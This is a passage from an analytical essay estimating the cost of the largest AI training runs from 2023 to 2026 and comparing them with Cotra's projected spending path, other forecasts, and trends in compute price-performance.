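The analyst suggests that GPT-5.5 may have had a pre-training run as large as Mythos 5's. If GPT-5.5 is the model that Altman called Spud, OpenAI paid for much of it out of its 2025 budget of $9 billion. In that case, if GPT-5.5 took the same share of the budget as GPT-4.5 did, it would have cost about $700 million.

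Budgets for the second half of 2026 are harder to convert to FLOP. Anthropic was spending at a rate of close to $40 billion a year in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, so its next large run could draw on nearly as much money as OpenAI's. But *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that half of that quarter's compute bill went to the short-term capacity that pushed the company into an operating loss. If this capacity cost three times the normal contract price, Anthropic's $9.9 billion bought only as much compute as $6.6 billion would have bought under long contracts. A share of the budget still gives a run's cost in dollars, but converting those dollars to FLOP at normal prices will overstate the run's size.

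### Grok 5 and Gemini 4

The best starting point for estimating the cost of xAI's and Google's runs is how much computing power each company had. A run that costs $1 billion at $2 per H100-hour takes 500 million H100-hours, or about 229,000 H100s running for three months. The table compares that number of H100s with Epoch AI's estimates of the computing power each developer was using in December 2025.

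| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | Share needed for a $1 billion run |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 13% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 14% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 23% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 37% |

All but SpaceXAI could have done such a run with a smaller share of their chips than GPT-4.5 probably used of OpenAI's. They may have chosen not to, because they have many other uses for them.

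SpaceXAI's 10-trillion-parameter model, which may or may not be Grok 5, has the same total size as the analyst's guess for Mythos 5. If it also has the same design and ratio of data to parameters, pre-training would cost $0.9 billion on H100s or $0.6–0.7 billion on Blackwell chips. Reinforcement learning on the scale of pre-training, which xAI said it had used for Grok 4, could double that. In April, Musk's seven models were sharing a data centre that was still growing, but by November Colossus 2 had more than enough chips.

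Google could have spent more on a single run. Using a sixth of DeepMind's chips, the proportion assumed for Mythos 5, would have cost $1.2 billion over three months at $2 per H100-equivalent hour, and using a third would have cost more than $2 billion. The supply of Google's TPUs was also rising fast. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which helps Google design and make them, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. That was more than DeepMind's whole capacity nine months earlier, although Anthropic and others also use TPUs.

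For Gemini 4, the answer also depends on how cost is measured. The rental estimate for Gemini Ultra was six times the amortised estimate. Even if the ratio were only two, a run that cost $1.2 billion at rental prices would have an amortised cost of $600 million.

### Has any run passed $1 billion?

Epoch AI labels its FLOP estimates high-precision, low-precision or speculative. It labels GPT-4.1's compute speculative and gives no specific estimate, but lists the model as probably above 10²⁵ FLOP because it performed better than GPT-4.5 and OpenAI had more hardware by then. Most of the evidence for individual runs in 2026 is similarly indirect, and the table separates it from the firmer figures.

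| Figure | Value | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's compute expense, July–September 2026 | $9.9 billion | Disclosed |
| OpenAI's compute spending, 2026 | $50 billion | Disclosed, as a forecast |
| Anthropic's capacity, December 2025 | 1.19 million H100-equivalents | Estimated by a research group |
| Capacity of Colossus 2, November 2026 | 1.5 million H100-equivalents | Estimated by a research group |
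| Mythos 5, pre-training | 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about $0.9 billion | Guessed from typical hardware |
| Mythos 5, with post-training | $1.1–1.7 billion | Guessed |
| GPT-5.5 | $0.7–0.9 billion | Guessed |
| OpenAI's largest run of 2026, possibly GPT-6 | $0.8–2.0 billion | Guessed from a disclosed budget |
| Grok 5 | $0.6–1.8 billion | Guessed from one model's reported size |
| Gemini 4, at rental prices | $1.2–2.2 billion | Guessed from capacity |

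No training run has been shown to have cost more than $1 billion. Every figure that attributes such a cost to a named model is a guess, and the guesses rely on some of the same inputs, especially the $2 hourly price and Epoch AI's capacity estimates. If large customers paid $1.50 an hour, most of the ranges would fall by a quarter.

Still, at least one company had probably completed such a run by the end of 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI all had enough chips, so the year would have passed without one only if all four had held back. The cost trend also supports this conclusion. If the record had grown from Grok 4's $490 million at Cottier and colleagues' rate of 2.4 times a year, it would have reached $1.2 billion by July 2026. At the rate of 3.5 times a year in Epoch AI's latest figures, it would have reached $1.7 billion. The odds for Mythos 5 alone are only somewhat better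 than even, because the guess with post-training is above $1 billion but Anthropic's budget is also consistent with a much cheaper run.

A run above $2 billion is merely possible. It would require that OpenAI gave its largest model a bigger share of R&D than GPT-4.5 had, that Google committed about a third of DeepMind's chips to the run, or that some developer trained on capacity rented at 2026's short-term prices.

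## The cost estimates set beside the projected path

Every central estimate of the most expensive run from 2023 to 2026 is below the projected path. Grok 4, the largest known run of 2025, cost about half of the $1 billion Cotra projected, or 40% after adjusting for inflation. But costs have been growing faster than the path rises after 2025. If they keep growing at their average rate since 2016, they will reach the path in 2027, most likely around April.

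Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars, and the path is in each year's dollars. Each share is the central estimate divided by the path's value.

| Year and run | Projected path | Amortised cost: low / central / high | Share of path | Rental cost: low / central / high | Share of path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, GPT-4 | 330 | 12 / 40 / 160 | 12% | 46 / 78 / 100 | 24% |
| 2023, Gemini Ultra | 330 | 6 / 30 / 150 | 9% | 87 / 191 / 420 | 58% |
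| 2024, Llama 3.1 405B | 640 | 43 / 55 / 67 | 9% | 46 / 77 / 170 | 12% |
| 2024, GPT-4.5 (released in 2025) | 640 | no estimate | | 205 / 390 / 750 | 61% |
| 2025, Grok 4 | 1,240 | 300 / 490 / 800 | 40% | 370 / 490 / 800 | 40% |
| 2026, guesses only | 1,800 | 490 / 980 / 2,000 | 54% | 500 / 1,300 / 2,200 | 72% |

The ranges reflect different kinds of uncertainty. The amortised ranges for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra are 90% intervals from Cottier and colleagues. GPT-4's rental range runs from the lower chip count at $1 an hour to the $100 million in Altman's remark. Gemini Ultra's rental range allows for an error of a factor of 2.2 in its FLOP, the average error when Epoch AI infers FLOP from test scores. Llama 3.1 405B's ranges reflect only uncertainty about prices, because Meta published the chip-hours. Grok 4's low figures assume cheaper hardware or rent, and its high figures assume 400 million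 chip-hours instead of 246 million.

The estimates in the last row are much weaker than those in the other rows. The central rental figure is the middle of the $0.8–2.0 billion range for OpenAI's largest run and is close to the middle of the range for Mythos 5 with post-training. The low figure allows for the possibility that no developer spent more than xAI did on Grok 4, and the high figure is the top of the range for Gemini 4. The amortised figures cover only Mythos 5's pre-training and are calculated from the cost of building data-centre capacity for 100,000 to 400,000 chips.

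Differences in dollar year cause only a small error. According to Our World in Data's *Hardware and energy cost to train notable AI systems* (2024), Epoch AI adjusts the costs in its dataset to 2023 dollars, so the GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra figures can be compared directly with the path in 2023 dollars. Grok 4's $490 million is in 2025 dollars. Converted to 2023 dollars, it is about $460 million, or 37% of the projected $1.24 billion instead of 40%.

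### How far below the path

The years 2023 and 2024 have two rows each. In 2023, GPT-4 was the more expensive run by amortised cost and Gemini Ultra by rental cost. For 2024, the most expensive run depends on whether runs are dated by completion or release. Cotra forecast when a run would finish, and GPT-4.5's run probably finished in September 2024, five months before its release. Counting it for 2024 puts that year at 61% of the projected path. By release date, the most expensive 2024 run with a usable estimate is Llama 3.1 405B, at 12%.

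The date training finished is the right one for this comparison, and using it also changes GPT-4's position relative to the projected path. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, when the interpolated path was at about $170 million. GPT-4's rental cost was 46% of that amount using Stanford HAI's price and 37% using the leaked price of $1 per A100-hour.

Before 2026, only the rental ranges for Gemini Ultra and GPT-4.5 reach the projected path, and the path values for their years are interpolated. The 2025 value is Cotra's own. To match it with Grok 4, xAI would have had to use 400 million chip-hours at $3 each, or $1.2 billion. Either assumption could be true, but probably not both. Grok 4 still cost about a third more than Cotra's conservative figure of $370 million.

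The early part of the projected path was hard to match partly because company budgets were small. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023, according to Epoch AI, so one run at that year's projected cost would have taken three-quarters of it. In the third quarter of 2026 the company spent $9.9 billion, and a run at that year's projected cost would have taken 18% of that amount.

### How fast costs grew

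Between the releases of GPT-4 in March 2023 and Grok 4 in July 2025, the cost of the most expensive run grew by a factor of 2.9 a year on the amortised figures and 2.2 a year on the rental figures. The projected path grows by a factor of 1.4 a year after 2025.

Most of the difference between annual growth factors of 2.9 and 2.2 comes from inconsistent methods of valuing chips. Cottier and colleagues valued GPT-4's chips as nearly two years old, while Epoch AI valued Grok 4's as new. Treating both as new raises GPT-4's amortised cost to about $67 million. Applying the older formula to both lowers Grok 4's to about $300 million. In either case, the cost grows by a factor of 2.4 a year.

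The rental figures err in the opposite direction because Stanford HAI priced GPT-4 at a cloud provider's published rate, while Epoch AI priced Grok 4 at a market rate of about $2 per GPU-hour. At the leaked rate of $1 per A100-hour, GPT-4 would have cost $63 million, and growth would again be 2.4 times a year.

These results match the long-run growth rate that Cottier and colleagues found for 2016 to 2023, but two models are a weak basis for a trend. If GPT-4 cost $67 million, the range for Grok 4's rental cost implies that costs grew by between 2.1 and 2.9 times a year.

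Starting from Gemini Ultra's $191 million instead would give growth of only 1.8 times a year to Grok 4. The $191 million reflects Google's list price more than the size of the run, because $1.50 for an hour of a TPU v4 is equivalent to about $5.40 for an hour of an H100. At the leaked A100 price, adjusted for the TPU's lower speed, Gemini Ultra would have cost about $110 million, and growth to Grok 4 would be 2.6 times a year.

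Growth was slower when measured by finishing dates. Nearly three years passed between the end of GPT-4's run and Grok 4's release, and spending grew by a factor of 2.0 a year over that period on the consistent figures. The interpolated path grows at almost the same rate, by a factor of about 1.9 a year before inflation, so actual spending did not clearly gain on the path before 2025. It was 37% of the projected amount when GPT-4 finished and 40% with Grok 4.

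If training costs catch up at all with the projected path after 2025, it is therefore mainly because the path's growth slows from about 1.9 times a year to 1.4 times. Developers don't need to increase their spending any faster than they already were.

### When the lines would cross

If both lines keep growing at steady rates, the time until they meet is

years until crossing = ln(path / cost) / ln(cost growth / path growth)

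In mid-2025, the projected path was at $1,240 million and Grok 4 cost $490 million. If training costs kept growing by a factor of 2.4 a year and the path by a factor of 1.41, both after inflation, costs would reach the path in about 1.75 years (ln(1,240/490) / ln(2.4/1.41) = 0.93 / 0.53). That would be in April 2027, when the most expensive run would cost about $2.3 billion in 2025 dollars.

On the same trend, the record cost of a training run would have passed $1.24 billion, Cotra's projection for 2025, in August 2026, about thirteen months late. The projected cost would have risen by then, so the record would take another eight months to catch up with it.

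Cotra gave a year for the $1 billion but no month, and many comparisons leave it in 2020 dollars. Both choices shift the crossing date:

| When in 2025 the $1 billion falls | Adjusted for inflation | Left in 2020 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the year | August 2027 | March 2027 |
| Middle of the year | April 2027 | November 2026 |
| End of the year | December 2026 | July 2026 |

Only the middle column makes a like-for-like comparison. Hadshar describes the $1 billion as the cost at the "start of period (2025)", which gives some support for dating it to the start of the year. Ignoring inflation makes the crossing five months earlier, enough for the lines to appear to have already met.

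The growth rate matters far more than either choice. The lines would cross in March 2028 if costs grew 2.0 times a year and in October 2026 if they grew 2.9 times a year, the two ends of Cottier and colleagues' 90% interval. Epoch AI now puts growth in training costs at 3.5 times a year, which would put the crossing in July 2026. The starting level matters about as much. At 2.4 times a year, the lines would cross in May 2026 if Grok 4 cost $800 million and in March 2028 if it cost $300 million.

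#### The test from 2026

If the record training cost had grown 2.4 times a year from Grok 4, it would have reached about $1.7 billion by early December 2026. At 3.5 times a year, it would have reached $2.9 billion. None of the guesses for named models exceeds $2.2 billion, so the evidence from 2026 fits the slower rate better, although outsiders could have missed a larger run.

The guesses are also compatible with much slower growth. If spending since Grok 4 had grown only as fast as the projected path, the gap between the two would not have narrowed, and the most expensive run so far would have cost about $800 million. That is within the range for GPT-5.5 and at the bottom of the range for OpenAI's largest run.

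Published estimates alone make the gap look wider. In the data that Poleg charts, the record cost through July 2026 was still about that of Grok 4, which is 27% of the projected path for 2026, down from 40% a year earlier. But Epoch AI has cost estimates for only some models, and Poleg warns that the record may change as Epoch adds more. The drop probably reflects companies' secrecy more than their spending.

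The projected path reached about $2.1 billion in current dollars by December 2026. Only the top of the estimated range for Gemini 4 is higher, so the cost of the largest training runs has probably not passed the projection yet.

### The verdict under other measures of cost

Someone who used acquisition cost would conclude the opposite, that Cotra's projection was far too low. The table shows each measure of cost divided by the projected cost for the same year, so 1 means an exact match.

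| Measure | GPT-4, 2023 | Grok 4, 2025 | Largest run of 2026 (guess) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amortised cost | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Rental cost | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| Development cost | 0.4–0.6 | 0.5–1.6 | 0.9–2.9 |
| Acquisition cost | 2.4 | 8 | 5.6 |

The chip count for Grok 4's acquisition cost comes from Ukrainska Pravda's *Training the Grok 4 AI cost $490 million*, which puts the Colossus cluster at more than 200,000 Nvidia GPUs. At $50,000 per GPU, including servers and networking, 200,000 would have cost $10 billion. If xAI used only half of them for the run, the ratio falls from 8 to 4. The 2026 figure assumes 200,000 H100-equivalents, which is the hardware guess for Mythos 5. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Amazon's New Carlisle site at $35 billion for 700,000 H100-equivalents, also $50,000 each.

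The ratio of acquisition cost to the projected path doesn't follow a steady trend. It falls between 2025 and 2026 because the cluster assumed for 2026 is no larger than Colossus was, while the path rises by almost half.

The comparison is most ambiguous for development cost. GPT-4's figure includes staff pay, while the other two exclude salaries and multiply the cost of the run by Cottier and colleagues' factor of 1.2 to 4 to account for experiments. At the median factor of 2.2, developing Grok 4 took about $1.1 billion of computation, or 87% of the projected amount, and development spending would have overtaken the projected path in about October 2025. With the much larger multipliers that company accounts suggest, it would have done so well before then.

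But Cotra's separate projection for whole projects is $2.5–12.4 billion for 2025, and Grok 4's $1.1 billion is less than half the low end of that range. Grok 4 is therefore below Cotra's projections whether the comparison is between whole projects or single training runs.

### How three other forecasts did

Forecasters with more recent information did not reliably do better than Cotra. The table scores her forecast and three others on the same runs. It uses rental cost for all but Cottier and colleagues' forecast, which is for amortised cost.

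| Forecast | Made in | Predicted cost | Estimated cost | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, for 2025 | 2020 | $1.24 billion | $490 million | 2.5 times too high |
| Superforecasters, by the end of 2024 | 2022 | $35 million | $390 million (GPT-4.5) | 11 times too low |
| Amodei, for models released by early 2025 | 2024 | Near $1 billion | $400 million (Grok 3) | 2.5 times too high |
| Amodei, for 2025 | 2024 | $5–10 billion | $490 million | 10–20 times too high |
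| Amodei, for 2026 | 2024 | $5–10 billion | $1.3 billion (guess) | 4–8 times too high |
| Cottier and colleagues, by the start of 2027 | 2024 | $1.1 billion in 2026 dollars | $1.0–1.3 billion (guess) | Close, if the guess is right |

#### The superforecasters

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how much developers would spend on computation for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024. The median forecast from just over thirty superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, was $35 million. Each also gave a 95th-percentile estimate, and the median of those was $70 million.

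When the tournament closed on 31 October 2022, GPT-4 had been finished for about two months. Its rental cost had already passed the superforecasters' median for the end of 2024, and probably their 95th percentile too. They couldn't have known this, and because the most expensive system Epoch AI had found by mid-2022 cost about $3.3 million, their median of $35 million must have looked like a generous allowance for growth. Hadshar reports that many of them estimated current costs and then added a modest multiplier, which works badly when the largest runs are secret.

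The size of their error depends on whether GPT-4.5 counts. The question covered unreleased models, so GPT-4.5 counts if its training run did end in September 2024. If it doesn't count, their median forecast was about 5.5 times lower than Gemini Ultra's $191 million, which is still a larger error than Cotra's for 2025.

The superforecasters' growth forecast was less accurate. Hadshar calculates that their medians for 2024 and 2050 imply a doubling time of 8.4 years, or growth of about 9% a year. That rate implies a median of roughly $300 million for 2050, an amount GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 had both passed by February 2025. The tournament's other experts were about a factor of ten closer to Cotra's numbers than the superforecasters were, though few of them specialised in AI.

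#### Dario Amodei

In April 2024, Amodei told the journalist Ezra Klein that current models cost about $100 million to train, give or take a factor of two or three. He said the models then in training, due for release later that year or early the next, were "closer in cost to $1 billion", and he expected costs to move towards "$5 or $10 billion" in 2025 and 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO believes leading AI models will soon cost up to ten billion dollars* (2024) reported the remarks.

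Cottier and colleagues took Amodei's figures to be amortised costs, but the transcript, reposted online as *KleinAmpdei Transcript Truncated*, suggests he meant rental costs. Just before giving the figures, he said that the number of chips multiplied by the time they run is essentially a dollar amount, because "you rent them by the hour".

His figure for current models was about right, since training GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra cost $78 million and $191 million at rental prices for compute. His figure for models in training was too high but defensible. Grok 3 and GPT-4.5, both released in February 2025, cost around $400 million each, which is proportionally closer to $1 billion (2.5 times as much) than to $100 million (a quarter as much).

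His own company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far cheaper, though Anthropic said its future models would be much bigger, according to Willison (2025).

Amodei's forecast for 2025 and 2026 was far too high. A $10 billion run in 2025 would have cost more than the roughly $7.4 billion that Anthropic spent on all its computation that year, and more than OpenAI's projected $9 billion for research and training. The highest guess for 2026, $2.2 billion, is less than half the low end of his range. Going from $100 million to $10 billion in two years would require costs to grow tenfold each year, four times the rate at which they had been rising.

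Amodei repeatedly predicted models costing $10 billion, though his date for them slipped by about a year. In an earlier interview with the venture capital firm a16z, he expected several developers to have models costing around $1 billion in 2024, and models costing several billion dollars, perhaps $10 billion, in 2025. By mid-2024, ITPro reported, he was placing the $10 billion and $100 billion marks in "2025, 2026, maybe 2027". Later that year, according to the Marketing AI Institute, he thought a single run might cost more than $10 billion in 2026. He headed a company that was raising money to pay for such runs, which gave him reason both to expect them and to talk about them.

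#### Epoch AI's extrapolation

Cottier and colleagues made the most modest forecast of the three, and it has been the most accurate so far. They projected a cost of $1 billion by the start of 2027, or about $1.1 billion in 2026 dollars, counting only publicly announced models.

If costs had grown 2.4 times a year from GPT-4's $40 million, a training run in July 2025 would have cost about $320 million in 2025 dollars. Epoch AI's later estimate for Grok 4 is $490 million, one and a half times as high. Almost all of the difference arises because Epoch valued Grok 4's chips as new. The formula used for GPT-4 gives about $300 million for Grok 4, within 10% of the extrapolation.

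Cottier and colleagues noted that their estimates might all be too low, in which case a billion-dollar run would come sooner. Their forecast falls due in a month, and outsiders may not be able to tell whether it was right. Several models announced in 2026 may have cost more than $1.1 billion, but no published amortised estimate for a named model is above Grok 4's. The forecast was easier than Cotra's in one respect, since it looked less than three years ahead from a run that had already taken place, while hers looked five years ahead from runs that cost a few million dollars.

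## Separating spending from cheaper computation

Grok 4 cost about 40% of what Cotra projected for the largest run of 2025, yet Epoch AI's estimate of its size, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is 25% above her projection. Both can be true because each dollar bought about three times as much computation as she expected. A simple identity separates the two effects:

observed FLOP / projected FLOP = (observed dollars / projected dollars) × (observed FLOP per dollar / projected FLOP per dollar)

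Dollars multiplied by FLOP per dollar always give FLOP, but an error in the estimated dollars makes one factor too large and the other too small.

Grok 4's $490 million is $395 million in 2020 dollars, or 1.27 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. Cotra projected $1 billion at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, so:

1.25 = 0.40 × 3.2

Leaving the cost in 2025 dollars gives 0.49 times the projected spending and 2.55 times the projected computation per dollar. The product is the same because inflation raises the first factor and lowers the second. The run was close to its projected size because spending was lower than projected and computation was cheaper, and the two differences nearly cancelled out. At Cotra's price-performance, xAI's money would have bought only 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, while Cotra's $1 billion would have bought 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP at xAI's.

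Cotra's August 2022 update raised the projected price-performance for 2025 to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, which lowers Grok 4 to 13% of the projected computation (0.40 of the projected spending × 0.33 of the projected FLOP per dollar). To deliver that many FLOP per dollar at 50% utilisation, an H100 would have to rent for 47 cents an hour with 16-bit numbers or 94 cents with 8-bit numbers, in 2020 dollars. Grok 4's chips cost about $1.60 an hour, also in 2020 dollars. Cotra's original and revised price-performance figures were each off by a factor of three, the first too low and the second too high.

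### Other runs from 2023 to 2026

The table applies the identity to the other large runs, using rental prices. Each entry is a ratio to the projected path, which is interpolated for 2023 and 2024.

| Run and path year | FLOP | Spending | FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 1.4 |
| Gemini Ultra, 2023 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 2024 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4.5, 2024 | 1.3 | 0.61 | 2.1 |
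| Grok 4, 2025 | 1.25 | 0.40 | 3.2 |
| Mythos 5, pre-training only, 2026 (guess) | 1.7 | 0.48 | 3.6 |

GPT-4 used much less computation than projected because spending was low and cheaper FLOP offset little of the shortfall. By 2025, cheaper FLOP more than offset the low spending. Part of this change comes from the high hourly prices Stanford HAI used for the 2023 models. With the leaked price for GPT-4, the model's last two ratios would be 0.19 and 1.7.

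The GPT-4.5 row uses the 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP implied by Andrej Karpathy's remark. Epoch AI inferred a lower figure, 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, from test scores. If that figure were right, OpenAI would have got only 0.65 times the projected FLOP per dollar in a year when Meta got twice the projected amount, which is another reason to distrust it.

The figure of 3.6 times the projected FLOP per dollar for Mythos 5 is an assumption, because the FLOP and the dollars both come from the same guess about the cluster. It is the ratio for an H100 that runs at 40% of its 8-bit peak and costs $2 an hour. At 20% of the peak, the run would have cost the same but used 0.84 times the projected computation, and its FLOP per dollar would have been 1.8 times the projection.

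Adding post-training moves the two factors in opposite directions. Suppose the whole run cost $1.3 billion, and a chip-hour of reinforcement learning yielded a quarter as many FLOP as one of pre-training. The total would be about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP:

2.0 = 0.72 × 2.7

Extrapolating from Grok 4 with Epoch AI's latest trends gives a larger run. Training computation grows by a factor of 5 each year and training costs by a factor of 3.5, which implies 1.43 times as many FLOP per dollar each year. One year after Grok 4, the largest run would have taken 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 3.4 times the projected amount, and cost almost exactly what was projected. A developer could have done this, since on the assumptions used for Mythos 5 it would have taken about 400,000 H100s for three months. That is less than a quarter of the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.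 But nobody has published an estimate that large for a named model.

In all these versions, spending on the largest run of 2026 is at or below the projection, and the run's computation ranges from slightly below the projection to more than three times it.

### How the cost measure changes the split

Between GPT-4 and Grok 4, the size of the largest run rose about 24-fold. How much of that came from spending depends on how analysts valued the chips:

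| Costs compared | Growth in spending | Growth in FLOP per dollar | Spending's share of the growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published amortised costs, $40 million and $490 million | 12 times | 1.9 times | 79% |
| Rental, with Stanford HAI's $78 million for GPT-4 | 6.3 times | 3.8 times | 58% |
| Rental, with the leaked $63 million for GPT-4 | 7.8 times | 3.1 times | 65% |
| Amortised, all chips valued as new, $67 million and $490 million | 7.3 times | 3.3 times | 63% |
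| Amortised, both by the older formula, $40 million and $300 million | 7.5 times | 3.2 times | 64% |

The last column compares logarithms because the two factors multiply. Costs are in nominal dollars. Adjusting for inflation would lower the growth in spending by about 6% and raise the growth in FLOP per dollar to match.

The published amortised costs overstate spending's share of the growth in computation, because Cottier and colleagues valued GPT-4's chips as used hardware and Epoch AI valued Grok 4's as new. Stanford HAI's high price for GPT-4 understates spending's share. The three comparisons that treat both runs alike all give Grok 4 about 7.5 times the spending and 3.2 times the FLOP per dollar of GPT-4, so roughly two-thirds of the growth came from spending more. Epoch AI likewise finds that most of the growth in training computation since 2010 came from increased spending, with a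 smaller contribution from hardware.

The choice of cost measure matters even more for a company that makes its own chips. Gemini Ultra used 0.77 times the computation in the interpolated projection. At rental prices, Google appears to have spent 0.58 times the projected amount and to have got 1.3 times the projected computation per dollar. At amortised cost, those figures become 0.09 and 8.5. Google's training was no more efficient in the second case, because the figures differ only in the value placed on its TPUs.

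### What made computation cheaper

FLOP per dollar depends on how fast a chip is, how much of that speed a run uses, and what an hour of the chip costs:

FLOP per dollar = peak FLOP per second × share of the peak achieved × 3,600 / price per chip-hour

The hourly price depends on the chip's purchase price and how quickly its owner recovers that price in rent. The table compares GPT-4, at the leaked rental cost, with Grok 4. The assumed purchase prices are $12,500 for each of OpenAI's A100s and $28,000 for each of xAI's H100s. The H100 price is Epoch AI's figure for 2024.

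| Driver | GPT-4 | Grok 4 | Effect on FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit FLOP per second per dollar of chip price | 2.5 × 10¹⁰ | 3.5 × 10¹⁰ | × 1.42 |
| Months of rent that add up to the chip's price | 15.5 | 19.3 | × 1.24 |
| Useful FLOP as a share of the 16-bit peak | 33% | 57% | × 1.74 |
| All three together | 3.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar | × 3.1 |

#### Chip prices

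Chip speed has risen much faster than speed per dollar. Rahman reports in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* that 16-bit performance has risen 36% a year. The H100 is 3.2 times as fast as the A100, but it cost 2.2 times as much, so a buyer got only 1.4 times the speed per dollar.

Epoch AI measures performance per dollar across the whole market by dividing the combined performance of all AI chips sold in a quarter by the money spent on them. After inflation, this measure has grown 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. It grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over. At the end of 2025, a dollar spent on Blackwell chips bought 1.8 times (GB200) or 2.3 times (GB300) as much performance as a dollar spent on an H100 at its 2025 price.

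Most of that improvement came too late for Grok 4, which xAI trained on H100s. A 2026 run could benefit, but possibly not in full. At $3.30 an hour, the late-2025 contract price assumed for Mythos 5's alternatives, a GB300 gives a renter only about 1.5 times as many FLOP per dollar as an H100 at $2 an hour. Either cloud companies kept part of the gain, or the newer chips need more expensive servers, whose cost Epoch AI's chip prices exclude.

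Google's TPU v6e and Amazon's Trainium 2 appear to offer even more performance per dollar, at 5.9 and 4.4 times the H100's. Epoch AI warns that these ratios overstate both chips' advantage, because it prices them at what Google and Amazon pay their manufacturing partners but prices Nvidia's chips at what outside customers pay. Anthropic, which rents Trainium chips from Amazon, would not get the full advantage.

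#### Number formats and utilisation

The 57% is the most important number in the table and the least certain. If it reflects 8-bit arithmetic, the higher peak speed of that format explains the whole gain over GPT-4, and utilisation fell slightly. If Epoch AI's FLOP figure is too high, the actual gain was smaller.

Epoch AI's measure of chip performance multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so doing twice as many operations on numbers with half as many bits leaves the score unchanged. The gain from switching to 8-bit training is therefore in addition to the 49% a year.

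Developers may not get the full doubling from 8-bit arithmetic in practice. DeepSeek-V3's largely 8-bit run did no more useful work per chip-hour than Meta's 16-bit run, although DeepSeek's chips had slower links between them, which puts 8-bit training at a disadvantage in this comparison. Still, assuming 40% utilisation of the 8-bit peak goes beyond what any large developer has documented.

Utilisation seems to have improved slowly. Epoch AI finds that it grew by a factor of about 1.1 a year among the 22 models for which it has estimates, with a 90% interval that includes no growth. Reinforcement learning is now lowering utilisation.

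#### Rental margins

Rents fell relative to chip prices between GPT-4 and Grok 4, but this trend has since reversed. The price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to The Technology Express' *Nvidia H100 Prices Surge as AI Demand Outpaces Supply*. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes this rise of about 40% to a surge in demand for models such as Claude and to newly funded AI companies looking for chips.

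At Epoch AI's 2025 price of $26,000 for an H100, rent at the October rate would have covered the chip's price in 21 months. At the higher March rate, it would have taken 15 months, about as long as for GPT-4's A100s. Because the rent rose while the chip's speed stayed the same, a renter got 28% fewer FLOP per dollar in March than in October.

Posted prices were still rising in the autumn. According to IntuitionLabs, Amazon's rate for reserved blocks of H100s rose from $5.19 to $5.97 an hour between August and October 2026, and the smaller provider Runpod raised its rate from $3.29 to $3.99. Small or short-term customers pay these prices, and a developer with a long contract would pay much less.

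For Mythos 5, the timing of the contract changes the split between spending and cheaper computation, but not the total FLOP. The 437 million chip-hours assumed for its pre-training would cost $740 million at the October price, or 0.41 times the projected spending, and $1.03 billion at the March price, or 0.57 times. FLOP per dollar would be 4.2 times the projection at the October price and 3.0 times at the March price.

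#### Why Cotra's price-performance was too low

The trend in chip prices explains little of the threefold gap for 2025. In Cotra's path, FLOP per dollar grows by a factor of 1.32 a year, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 1.35 for long-run growth in hardware price-performance.

Much of the gap already existed in 2020. A V100 rented at $1 an hour and run at 35% utilisation delivered 1.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar that year, 1.6 times the 1.0 × 10¹⁷ on Cotra's path extended back to 2020. The remaining factor of 2 arose between 2020 and 2025, when FLOP per dollar rose eightfold from the V100 to Grok 4 but only fourfold on Cotra's path. The H100's peak performance is 7.9 times the V100's, and xAI's apparently higher utilisation almost exactly offset the higher rent.

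If that share was really 35%, FLOP per dollar rose only about fivefold after 2020. Cotra's forecast of the improvement would then have been nearly right, and most of her error would have come from a starting figure that was too low.

### How errors carry through

The three quantities in the identity share inputs, so their errors are not independent. Grok 4's cost is its chip-hours multiplied by an hourly price, and its FLOP are its chip-hours multiplied by the useful work per hour. Overestimating the chip-hours raises spending and FLOP by the same proportion, so FLOP per dollar doesn't change. If the hourly price is too high, spending is overestimated and FLOP per dollar is underestimated, while FLOP is unaffected.

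| Assumption for Grok 4 | FLOP | Spending | FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central estimates | 1.25 | 0.40 | 3.2 |
| $1.50 per chip-hour | 1.25 | 0.30 | 4.2 |
| $3 per chip-hour | 1.25 | 0.60 | 2.1 |
| 35% utilisation, with 246 million chip-hours | 0.77 | 0.40 | 1.9 |
| 35% utilisation, with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.25 | 0.65 | 1.9 |

The two rows at 35% utilisation show two ways to resolve the mismatch between Epoch AI's FLOP and chip-hour figures. In one, the FLOP figure is wrong and the run was smaller than Cotra projected. In the other, the chip-hours are wrong and the run was bigger than she projected but also cost more. Both rows have the same FLOP per dollar, about twice the projection.

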